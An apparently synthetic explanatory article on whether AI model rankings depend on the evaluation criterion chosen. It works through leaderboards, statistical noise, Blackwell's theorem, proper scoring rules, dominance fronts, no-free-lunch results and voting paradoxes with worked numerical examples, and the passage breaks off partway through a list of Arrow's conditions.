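# Whether any AI model is best under every evaluation criterion, or rankings depend on the criterion chosen

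## What it means for a ranking to depend on its criterion

An AI leaderboard is a table that ranks AI models from best to worst by their results on one or more tests. Companies quote leaderboards when they launch a model, buyers consult them before choosing one, and researchers use them to track progress. Most readers take the top model to be the best one, which is safe only if it would also come first under any other sensible test.

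Two public tables from October 2026 rank the same two models in opposite order. The Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), a weighted average of nine tests, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 58 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in sixth with 50. (Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.) On Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models, Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 points and Opus 5.5 followed with 1507, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). A buyer who wanted the top model would therefore have picked a different one depending on the table, though the comparison is slightly imperfect because Artificial Analysis ran Opus 5.5 at its "max" effort setting and Arena ran it at "high".

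### How a leaderboard comes about

To rank AI models, somebody has to pick the models, collect the inputs, choose a metric, combine the results and sort them. Each step involves choices, and Artificial Analysis's published methodology shows how many.

One part of a criterion is the choice of inputs. The index consists mainly of English text tasks, and the firm reports multilingual performance separately. Another part is the metric. On AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office-automation tasks, an agent that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task, however much of the work it finished. Someone who cared only about finished work would drop that rule. For most tests, the firm counts a model's first attempt. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calculated that scores on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, rise by 17.7 to 20.4 points under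 a more generous rule that requires only one success in four attempts.

Test conditions also matter, including the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts. Huang found that OpenAI's o4-mini solved from 42.1% to 98.9% of tau2-bench's telecom tasks, depending on which of four run modes the testers used.

The last choice is how to weight the categories. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up 25% of the index, but nothing about the models requires coding to count as much as science. The firm also keeps revising the index, and its version history lists nine versions for 2026. Some revisions hardly change the ranking. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grader models in August, the order stayed largely the same and Claude Opus 5 kept first place with 63. But that 63 and the later model's 58 come from different versions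 of the index, and Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that such a gap may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

A *criterion* is the whole rule for ranking models: what the testers measure, on which inputs, under which conditions, and how they combine the results. A *rank reversal* happens when two models change places because the criterion changed, though neither model did. As *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out, a benchmark result is an observation that a model, an instrument and a protocol produce together, not an intrinsic property of the model.

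### What a score stands for

Test questions usually stand in for something else that people care about, which measurement theory describes with two terms. The *estimand* is the quantity in the world that testers want a score to estimate, such as the share of all customer requests that a model would handle correctly. The *construct* is the property they want the test to measure, such as safety or bias.

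*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. This is indisputable as a statement about those patients. A doctor who expects the same of future patients is making a claim about the estimand, and needs the trial's patients to resemble the future ones. A doctor who calls the new treatment *better* is making a still larger claim, because "better" may also depend on side effects and cost.

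*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the conditions under which a model's error on a benchmark approximates its expected error on new cases: the test data are independent of the models (nobody trained on them), they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. If the user's inputs differ from those in the test (distribution shift), the score estimates performance on inputs like the test's rather than the user's. Even if all the conditions hold, the testers may have measured the wrong construct.

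### A worked example

Suppose users ask a model two kinds of question, routine ones and rare, dangerous ones. Model A answers 90% of the routine questions and 60% of the dangerous ones correctly. Model B manages 85% and 75%. Let $w$ be the share of dangerous questions. The overall accuracies, in percent, are

$$A: 90(1-w)+60w = 90-30w, \qquad B: 85(1-w)+75w = 85-10w.$$

A leads B by $5-20w$ points, where $w$ is the share of dangerous questions, so A is ahead only when $w$ is below 25%. If 10% of the questions are dangerous, A wins by 87 to 84. If 40% are, B wins by 81 to 78, even though neither model has been retrained.

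If a third model, C, scores 95% and 80% on the two kinds of question, its overall accuracy is $95-15w$. C leads at every value of $w$ because it beats both A and B on both kinds of question, which decision theorists call dominance. A model that comes first under every criterion in a stated class is a *criterion-free winner* for that class. C is one for the class of all weightings of the two accuracies. Between A and B alone, there is no such winner.

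Huang's general measure of how secure a lead is, the "sign-flip radius", is the smallest change in the weights that eliminates the lead. If 10% of the test questions are dangerous, 15 percentage points of weight have to move to eliminate A's lead over B. Huang adds the weight removed from one side to the weight added to the other, so the radius is 0.30. C's lead over either rival has an infinite radius because no shift of weight eliminates it.

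Often nobody chooses $w$ deliberately. A plain average counts every question equally, so the mix of questions collected determines the weights. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that when a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions differs from the mix its users care about, the conclusions can differ too. It also describes a worse case, where the benchmark has no questions in some range of difficulty. Similarly, a test without dangerous questions has $w=0$, so B could improve from 75% to 100% on them without raising its score.

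The harm done by a wrong answer affects the ranking in the same way as how often each kind of question comes up. Suppose a wrong answer to a dangerous question does ten times the harm of a wrong answer to a routine one. Then A does less total harm than B only if dangerous questions make up less than about 3% of all questions. Two people can agree on every accuracy figure and on how often each kind of question comes up, and still rank A and B differently because they disagree about how much harm each kind of wrong answer does.

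### Why the class of criteria has to be stated

C wins under every weighting, but not under every conceivable criterion. If models are ranked by their share of wrong answers, highest first, C comes last. More generally, any model that ever answers differently from a rival will lose to it under a criterion that counts the rival's answers as correct wherever the two differ. With no limit on the criteria, being best under all of them is therefore trivially impossible, so a model's failure to do so is not evidence about AI.

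A criterion can also be precise without being sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this definition exactly, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

Whether one model is best under every criterion therefore depends on which criteria are *admissible*, so that class has to be stated. If everyone agrees that dangerous questions make up at most 20% of real use, A beats B under every admissible criterion. If the share can be as high as 30%, neither model beats the other under every admissible criterion. Including price widens the class further. In Huang's analysis of tau2-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads on success alone, but o4-mini overtakes it for a buyer who would give up slightly more than five points of success rate to save a dollar per task. Some people avoid setting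 weights by treating each metric as a vote, but this has its own problems, including majority cycles, which *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) connects to Arrow's impossibility theorem.

A good deal of disagreement about whether there is a "best model" is really disagreement about which criteria to admit.

### Reversal or noise

The example treated the accuracies as known. In practice, testers estimate them from a limited number of questions, so two models can swap places by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The 95% confidence interval for that model's accuracy therefore extends about 8 points in each direction.

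A ranking should account for uncertainty in the scores, but two models can sometimes be ranked even when their confidence intervals overlap, contrary to a common rule of thumb. Both models answer the same questions, so a hard question lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends computing differences question by question.

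*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as resolved only if the interval for the *difference* between them excludes zero. This is a better rule than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. If one model solves 800 of 1,000 questions and another solves 770, their separate intervals are about 77.5% to 82.5% and 74.4% to 79.6%, which overlap. But if their results differ on only 50 questions, with the stronger model solving 40 of these and the weaker model the other 10, the difference is 3 points with a margin of about 1.4, so the order is clear.

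*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) follows the same practice and treats the top of its leaderboard as a band of indistinguishable systems. (It also claims that systems with non-overlapping intervals can fail to separate in a paired test. For ordinary symmetric intervals at the same confidence level this cannot happen, since the standard error of a difference never exceeds the sum of the two standard errors.)

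Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software issues, weighting each code repository equally. Using a minimum gap of 2 points, he judged 5 pairs stable and 39 unresolved, and in one pair the conclusion depended on the weighting. After he corrected for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a resolved order. If two of these submissions traded places under a new criterion, that would therefore be weak evidence of a reversal, because their original order was not clearly established.

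The same caution applies to a more striking case from his paper. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded web-agent runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by human experts' labels, while GPT-4o ranks first by labels from an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. The two agents may be nearly equal despite this apparent reversal. By the experts' labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds in 30.0% of tasks (interval 25.0 to 35.6) and GPT-4o in 27.6% (interval 22.0 to 33.5), with each benchmark counting equally.

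More data reduces the noise in a ranking but does not remove its real dependence on the criterion. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) separates the two by computing two intervals for a model's rank. A confidence interval covers the model's true rank on one task, and it narrows with more observations on that task. A prediction interval covers its rank on a new task of the same kind, and it stays wide if the model really is strong on some tasks and weak on others. A million more questions would measure the accuracies of A and B to several decimal places, but they would still cross at 25%.

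### Three kinds of stability, and two ways to measure agreement

"The rankings are stable" can mean that the same model wins under all admissible criteria, that the same model wins under most of them, or that the order stays roughly the same while places near the top change. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

In *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second in all six programming languages, while some of the five models below them changed places. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, the winner depended partly on the language. Gemini 3.5 Flash was best overall and in 55 of 91 languages. Another model beat it in the other 36, though the difference was statistically significant in only 8. The relative order of the models stayed largely the same across languages, so the study supports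 both the claim that rankings are stable and the claim that the overall winner is not the best model for some languages.

*CoEval* (2026) compared six older, mostly small models in four domains and found three different winners. The model with the best pooled score was the best choice only for legal analysis. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) also describes sharp differences between prompt categories in Arena's votes, especially for data processing and mathematics.

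To put a number on the rough order, researchers often use *Kendall's tau*. It compares two rankings pair by pair: count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. Add a fourth model, D, to the example:

| Model | Routine | Dangerous | Equal weights |
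|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| C | 95 | 80 | 87.5 |
| D | 80 | 65 | 72.5 |

On routine questions the order is C, A, B, D. On dangerous ones it is C, B, D, A. Four models make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on four of them and disagree on two (A against B, and A against D). Kendall's tau is therefore $(4-2)/6$, or about 0.33, which is low even though C ranks first both times. The rankings C, A, B, D and A, C, B, D differ on only one pair, so their tau is 0.67, twice as high, even though the top model changes.

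*Kendall's W* similarly measures agreement among several rankings at once, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. It uses the sum of the places each model took, which over the three columns of the table is 3 for C, 7 for B, 9 for A and 11 for D. These sums would be close to their average of 7.5 if the rankings had nothing in common, and would be 3, 6, 9 and 12 if the rankings were identical. W is the sum of squared distances from the average, here 35, divided by its largest possible value, which for $m$ rankings of $n$ models is $m^2(n^3-n)/12$, here 45. W is therefore about 0.78.

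Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. If the first two of 100 models change places, only one of the 4,950 pairs changes order, and tau is still above 0.999. Noise, by contrast, can lower tau even when the criterion stays the same, because two samples of questions from the same source will order nearly tied models differently. A tau of 0.8 between two criteria is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tau between rankings that use the same criterion but different samples of questions.

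## When one model is better under every criterion

Model C was more accurate on both kinds of question, so it ranked first under every weighting. Conversely, a model that ranks first under every weighting must be at least as accurate as its rivals on each kind of question, because one of the weightings puts all the weight on that kind.

Often no model is better than all the others under every criterion. Dominance gives only a partial order, which eliminates the dominated models and leaves the rest unranked. Some undominated models are still poor choices. Suppose one model scores 90% and 60% on two kinds of question, a second scores 60% and 90%, and a third scores 70% on both. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but the third never ranks first, because under any weighting at least one of the others scores 75% or more. A user who tossed a coin for each question to choose between the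 first two would average 75% on both kinds and beat the third on both. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, set out the general result that every undominated option is best under some weighting, provided there are finitely many kinds of situation and users can choose between options at random.

### Blackwell's theorem

Weighted averages are a fairly narrow class of criteria. People who use a model's output choose what to do with it, and they have different options and different stakes. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every such user.

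In his setting, the state of the world is unknown (a request may be harmful or harmless), and an information source emits a signal whose probabilities depend on the state. A decision maker starts with a probability for each state, updates it on seeing the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Blackwell's theorem is that, for two sources X and Y, these two conditions are equivalent:

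- Every decision maker does at least as well with X as with Y, whatever their available actions, utilities and initial probabilities.
- Y is a *garbling* of X, meaning a noisier version of it. Some random procedure turns each signal of X into a signal of Y without using the true state, and reproduces Y's signal probabilities in every state.

If we write each source as a matrix of signal probabilities, with one row per state, the second condition is $Y = XM$, where $M$ has no negative entries and each of its rows sums to 1.

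The second condition implies the first because someone who has X can add the noise themselves and then do whatever they would have done with Y, so having X can't leave them worse off. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if no way of adding noise to X reproduces Y, then Y is strictly better in some decision problem. So when neither source is a garbling of the other, as is the case for most pairs, each is better in some decision problem.

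### Three content filters

Suppose half of all requests to a chatbot are harmful, and a content filter estimates the probability that each request is harmful. The filter is *calibrated* if, among requests given probability $p$, a share $p$ is harmful.

For example, two calibrated filters, P and Q, might estimate the probability that a request is harmful. P outputs 0 for 25% of requests and 2/3 for the rest, so it clears half of the harmless requests with certainty. Q outputs 1/3 for 75% of requests and 1 for the rest, so it catches half of the harmful requests with certainty.

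The chatbot's operator loses $t$ for each harmless request blocked and $1-t$ for each harmful request let through. For a request with output $p$, the operator loses $(1-p)t$ on average by blocking it and $p(1-t)$ by letting it through, so the operator should block whenever $p$ is greater than $t$.

At $t=0.2$, missing a harmful request is a worse mistake than blocking a harmless one. With P, the operator blocks every request rated 2/3, including harmless ones that make up 25% of all requests, so the average loss is $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$ per request. With Q, both possible outputs are above 0.2, so the operator blocks everything and the average loss is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. At $t=0.8$, blocking a harmless request is the worse mistake, and Q has the lower loss. With P, the operator lets everything through and misses all the harmful requests, while with Q the operator still blocks the requests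 that are certainly harmful.

A third filter, R, outputs 0 for half of the requests and 1 for the other half, and is always correct.

| $t$ | Loss with P | Loss with Q | Loss with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

R beats both P and Q at every $t$ strictly between 0 and 1. P beats Q when $t$ is below 0.5 and loses to it when $t$ is above 0.5. A leaderboard that counted outputs above 50% as "harmful" would give P and Q the same accuracy, 75%, even though every operator whose $t$ is not exactly 0.5 has a reason to prefer one of them.

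Blackwell's condition gives the same result. R can imitate P if every harmful request gets 2/3 and a coin toss gives each harmless one either 0 or 2/3. R can imitate Q if every harmless request gets 1/3 and a coin toss gives each harmful one either 1/3 or 1. But P and Q can't imitate each other. Q gives the same output to all the harmless requests and half of the harmful ones, so any noise that turned some of those outputs into 0 would also give 0 to some harmful requests, which P never does. Similarly, P can't imitate Q because any noise that turned some of P's 2/3 outputs into 1 would also give 1 to some harmless requests, which Q never does.

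Like R, the combination of P and Q is at least as good as each of them at every $t$. An operator who ran both could identify 25% of requests as harmless and 25% as harmful, and each of the remaining 50% would have an even chance of being harmful. This combination is the least informative calibrated filter that is at least as good as both P and Q at every $t$.

### A test that uses only the outputs

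For calibrated forecasters of a yes-or-no outcome, nobody has to search for a garbling. Let $F(p)$ be the share of requests with an output of at most $p$. The *super-cumulative distribution function* is the area under $F$ up to $t$:

$$S(t) = \int_0^t F(p)\,dp.$$

One calibrated forecaster is better than another for every decision problem exactly when its $S(t)$ is at least as high at every $t$ from 0 to 1. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) states this version of Blackwell's result and builds on it.

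In the filter example, $S(t)$ is the average amount of money that a filter saves per request. An operator who has no filter and blocks everything loses $t/2$ per request. With a filter, the operator lets through the requests with outputs below $t$ and saves $t-p$ on each, so the average loss is $t/2 - S(t)$. At $t=0.2$, $S(t)$ is 0.05 for P and 0 for Q. At $t=0.8$, it is 0.30 for P and 0.35 for Q. The two curves cross at $t=0.5$, so neither filter dominates. For R, $S(t)=t/2$, which is the highest value possible.

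A choice between blocking and letting through can stand in for every decision problem, including those with many possible actions, because the best expected utility someone can get at probability $p$ is a convex function of $p$. A convex function is a straight line plus a weighted sum of functions with one kink each. The straight line adds the same average amount for all calibrated forecasters, because their outputs have the same mean. Each kink corresponds to the operator's problem at one value of $t$, so a filter that does better at every $t$ also does better on every weighted sum.

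### How much better, and what if the probabilities are wrong?

Blackwell's order has two limits in practice. It leaves many pairs unranked without saying whether the disagreement matters, and it assumes calibration, which real models rarely achieve. Feng and colleagues address both with the *informativeness gap*. The gap of X over Y is the largest advantage in expected payoff that X gives over Y in any decision problem, where the difference between a harmful and a harmless request changes the payoff of any action by at most 1. (Without some limit of this kind, anyone could make the gap as large as they liked by raising the stakes.)

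For calibrated forecasters, the gap is twice the largest amount by which X's curve exceeds Y's:

$$\text{gap}(X,Y) = 2\max_t\,[S_X(t)-S_Y(t)].$$

The gap of P over Q is 1/6, at $t=1/3$, and the gap of Q over P is also 1/6, at $t=2/3$. The gap of R over P is 1/3, and the gap of P over R is zero. The two gaps for a pair of models therefore give more information than Blackwell's order. If one model's gap over another is large and the reverse gap is 0.001, a provider who doesn't know its users' costs can safely choose the first model, even though, strictly, neither dominates.

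For forecasters that are not calibrated, the measure assumes that users take the outputs at face value. Let $\kappa(p)$ be the share of requests with output $p$ that really are harmful, and $f(p)$ the density of outputs. The formula is the same, except that each curve becomes

$$S(t) + \int_0^t (p-\kappa(p))\,f(p)\,dp.$$

In the filter example this adjusted curve is again the saving compared with blocking everything, now for an operator who believes the filter.

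Good calibration does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated and tells people nothing new. Feng and colleagues compare it with one who correctly gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days, and on the others gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. This second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but it is at least as good for every decision. (They also claim that a forecaster who gives 99% before every rainy day and 1% before every dry one would do worse than the constant 50% for some decisions. With those numbers it can't. Anyone who acts differently on hearing 99% instead of 50% switches to an action that pays more if it rains, and it does rain.)

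Miscalibration can still cause large losses. Suppose a filter outputs 49% for every harmful request and 51% for every harmless one. An operator with $t=0.5$ who trusts it makes the wrong decision every time and loses 0.5 per request, against 0.25 with a constant output of 50%. An operator who noticed the pattern could reverse the outputs and have a perfect filter. The informativeness gap therefore measures how useful a model's outputs are without correction, which can be very different from how much information they contain.

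The same kind of example shows why no measure of informativeness is ideal. This filter's outputs are all within one percentage point of 50%, so a measure that changes only slightly when outputs change slightly must give it almost the same rating as the constant forecaster. Feng and colleagues prove that no measure can have this continuity and also track the informativeness gap closely in both directions. Their own measure is not continuous, but it is easy to estimate. It requires only pairs of outputs and outcomes, and the number of pairs grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

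They also tried the measure on four language models that forecast weather and Bitcoin prices. Most pairs were comparable if they allowed a very small tolerance. This suggests that cases like P and Q may be less common in practice than in theory, though four models and two subjects are a small sample. The measure also separated some models that standard metrics ranked in conflicting orders or nearly tied. Several common recalibration methods reduced a model's measured calibration error, so they would count as improvements in a ranking by that error alone, but they made the model less useful for decisions in a substantial fraction of tasks.

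### Why good scoring rules can disagree

Most leaderboards for forecasts use a *scoring rule*, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a loss without reference to users' decisions. A rule is *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. The two best-known strictly proper rules for yes-or-no outcomes are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of the event and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

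All strictly proper rules agree on which forecast is perfect, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. To see why, write $\ell_t(p,y)$ for the operator's loss at a given $t$. Both scores are weighted sums of these losses:

$$\text{Brier score} = \int_0^1 2\,\ell_t(p,y)\,dt, \qquad \text{log score} = \int_0^1 \frac{\ell_t(p,y)}{t(1-t)}\,dt.$$

The Brier score weights every $t$ equally, while the log score gives much more weight to values near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing a mix of users, much as choosing test questions meant choosing the share of dangerous ones.

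Two other calibrated filters also receive requests of which half are harmful. One is certain about 60% of requests, for which it outputs 0 or 1 and is always correct, and it outputs 1/2 for the rest. The other is never certain and outputs 0.1 for half of the requests and 0.9 for the other half.

| | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes certain | 80% | 0.100 | 0.277 |
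| Never certain | 90% | 0.090 | 0.325 |

The never-certain filter does better on accuracy and the Brier score but worse on the log score. At $t=0.05$, an operator using it has to block everything and loses 0.025 per request, while an operator using the other filter can let the certainly harmless requests through and loses only 0.01. The log score gives more weight to operators like these.

If one calibrated forecaster dominates another in Blackwell's sense, by contrast, its loss is at least as low at every $t$, so it does at least as well under every proper scoring rule. P therefore cannot beat R under any such rule. Agreement between two rules is weaker evidence than dominance. P and Q tie on both the Brier score and the log score because both rules treat the two kinds of mistake symmetrically, but P is still the right choice for some operators and Q for others.

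Even whether a forecasting method is dominated can depend on the score. Polson and Zantedeschi discuss a classical example of forecasting the next event from the events so far. The obvious method is to report the observed frequency: after three harmless requests in a row, it gives a 0% chance that the next one is harmful. If that request is harmful, the log score is infinite. A method that adds half an event to the count of each outcome gives 12.5% instead. Its log score is always finite, and under that score it beats the obvious method whatever the true frequency is.

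That dominance disappears under the Brier score. If 1% of requests are harmful, the observed frequency after three requests has an average squared distance of about 0.003 from the true rate, compared with 0.017 for the adjusted method. If half are harmful, the adjusted method is better, at 0.047 compared with 0.083. Polson and Zantedeschi extend the point to whole systems, which may combine a predictor with a safety monitor and a layer that reports uncertainty. They prove that optimality in one of four standard senses does not imply optimality in any of the others, though they don't claim that the four conflict in practice.

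*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares 51 models on 101 datasets under many scoring rules. The models predict a number, such as a house price, from a table of data. Many of them output a whole probability distribution, but the usual benchmarks check only a single best guess, for example by root mean squared error. The scoring rules in ScoringBench include the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which compares the predicted distribution with the actual value at every possible threshold.

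As of September 2026, model rankings changed with the scoring rule, and some models that did well at predicting single values ranked lower at predicting full distributions. Rules from the same family gave similar rankings. The method of combining results across datasets mattered much less. Rankings based only on the models' ranks on each dataset had an average correlation of about 0.97 with rankings based on the sizes of the differences between models. Developers can also train for a particular rule. Fine-tuning TabPFN-2.5 with a score related to CRPS improved its average CRPS rank from 18.2 to 11.1.

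For a user choosing among the leading models, the choice of scoring rule may change which one comes first without making much difference to the quality of the predictions. The two leaders on CRPS, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3, had average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73, and the differences between the leader and the fine-tuned models behind it were in the range statisticians call negligible. The leading group was clearly better than older methods based on decision trees.

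Landsgesell and colleagues also cite a more extreme case. In a 2013 study by Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers, rankings by the Brier score and by the log score had a rank correlation of only 0.15, on the same scale as Kendall's tau.

### Reporting the undominated models

If no model dominates all the others, evaluators can still list the models that no other model dominates. This is trivial with one score per model, but benchmarks usually have many datasets and several metrics, and some metrics only rank the models. For example, a robustness rating of "high" is better than "medium", but nobody can convert the difference into points of accuracy.

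*Generalized stochastic dominance* compares models that are scored by several metrics on several datasets. It considers every utility function that rises when all the metrics improve and that, where differences in a metric are meaningful, counts a larger improvement for more than a smaller one. One model dominates another if its average utility over the datasets is at least as high under every such function and higher under at least one. The *generalized stochastic dominance front* is the set of models that no other model dominates.

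Suppose three models have the following scores on four datasets, sorted from lowest to highest:

| Model | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 75 |
| Second | 50, 65, 80, 85 | 70 |
| Third | 40, 75, 85, 95 | 73.75 |

The front shrinks as people agree on more about the metrics. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, the first model dominates the second because it is at least as good at every position in the sorted list. It doesn't dominate the third, because someone who can't accept any score below 50 prefers the first model, while someone who wants as many scores above 74 as possible prefers the third. The front therefore contains the first and third models. If every extra point is worth the same, only the averages matter, and the front contains only the first model.

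The datasets are only a sample of those that users might care about, so the Pareto front also needs a statistical test. To show that a new model belongs on the front, evaluators must reject, for each rival, the hypothesis that the rival dominates it. One way to test this is to randomly swap the two models' results within each dataset many times and check how often these swaps produce a pattern as strong as the real one. Failing to reject the hypothesis doesn't prove that the rival dominates, since there may be too few datasets.

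Unlike voting over metrics, dominance can't produce cycles, but it may leave a user with many models to choose from. The number left on the Pareto front depends heavily on how correlated the metrics are. If two models are compared on $k$ unrelated metrics, the chance that one model wins on every metric is $2^{1-k}$, which is 6% for five metrics and 0.2% for ten. With enough unrelated metrics, nearly every model is on the front. If ten metrics mostly rise and fall together, one model can beat the rest on all of them.

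### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

People sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorems as proof that there can be no best model. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997, for algorithms that search for a good input to an unknown function. Take a finite set of inputs and a finite set of possible values, and let $f$ range over every function from the first to the second. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$ that never try the same input twice, any number of steps $m$, and any sequence $d$ of $m$ observed values,

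$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2).$$

If every function counts equally, any two search algorithms have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on the observed values. Random search therefore does as well on average as the most sophisticated method.

Wolpert had already proved similar results for machine learning. Suppose a model has learned from some labelled examples and must now answer three new yes-or-no questions. There are eight possible combinations of correct answers. Whatever the model answers, it gets all three right under one combination, two right under three combinations, one right under another three, and none right under the last. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the model averages 1.5 correct answers out of 3, whichever model it is and however it was trained.

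The argument works because, for every combination on which one model beats another, reversing the correct answers wherever the two models differ gives a combination on which the first model loses by the same margin.

The average over all problems is a poor guide to real ones because nearly all of those problems are noise. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions, which have $2^{1000}$ possible answer keys. Computer programs of 900 bits or less can produce fewer than $2^{901}$ of these, so less than one key in $2^{99}$ has enough of a pattern to be shortened by even a tenth. For all the other keys, knowing some of the answers gives almost no help with the rest, and learning is close to useless. Real problems such as translation or spam detection have patterns, or no model could learn them. How simple a pattern looks depends partly on the programming language used to describe it, so this argument doesn't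 identify the best learning method. But it does show that weighting all possible problems equally is a strong assumption about the world, and any successful prediction is evidence against it.

Wolpert and Macready used the equal weighting to count problems and did not claim that it describes the world. The count implies that a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on the rest, taken together. One model can therefore still beat another on every problem that anyone cares about, as long as its losses are on answer keys that never occur.

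## Combining several criteria into one ranking

If no model is best on every criterion, a complete ranking requires a rule for settling conflicts between the criteria. One approach, which seems to avoid choosing weights, is to treat each metric's ranking of the models as a ballot and combine the ballots with a voting rule. Social choice theory is the study of such rules, and the Marquis de Condorcet described their best-known problem in 1785.

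### Majority cycles

Under *pairwise majority*, one model ranks above another if it does better on more of the metrics. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues apply this rule to results from HELM, a Stanford project that records several metrics for each language model. The test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The models are old by now, but they illustrate the problem well. These are the results of three of them on formal logic:

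| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

In this comparison of accuracy, time and answer length, less time and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to one of the others on two of the three metrics, so no ranking can place every model above the one it beats on two metrics.

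Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched 20 combinations of three metrics, and 23 models form 1,771 groups of three, so each subject had up to 35,420 chances to produce a cycle. One was enough for a subject to count, so cycles could still be rare within those 51 subjects.

A majority vote also ignores the size of each difference, which would be a problem even without the cycle. In the example, GPT-4 is 25 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 but loses the vote because it is worse by 0.08 seconds and about a sixth of a byte.

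### When a new model reorders the old ones

Averaging each model's ranks across the metrics can't produce a cycle, because every model gets a single number. The *Borda count*, which awards points for each rank, gives the same order. The *mean win rate*, the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins, also gives this order if there are no ties. But under all of these rules, a model's result depends on which other models are included.

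For world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models with complete results by their average place on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Meta's Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Qwen1.5 rose to third and GPT-3.5 to fourth, while Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of these three models, only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on time. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects.

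Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example in which the voters are nine tasks. Call the models E, F and G, and the newcomer H:

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after H joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | E, F, G | E, F, H, G |
| 3 | F, G, E | F, H, G, E |
| 2 | G, E, F | G, E, F, H |

Adding H breaks a tie between E and F in F's favor, even though E beats F on six of the nine tasks and nobody would choose H, which is worse than F on every task. Before H is added, E and F have ten head-to-head wins each and G has seven. Comparisons with H add six wins for E and nine for F, so F leads by 19 to 16. (The paper lists 17 for E, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

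### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule avoids all of these problems. Suppose there are at least three models and two metrics, and the rule uses only the order of the models on each metric. Evaluators might reasonably want five things:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the metrics.
- *Social ordering.* The result is a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
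- *Weak Pareto.* A model that does better than another on every metric ranks above it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The order of two models depends only on how each metric orders those two, so other models make no difference.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No single metric settles every comparison regardless of the rest.

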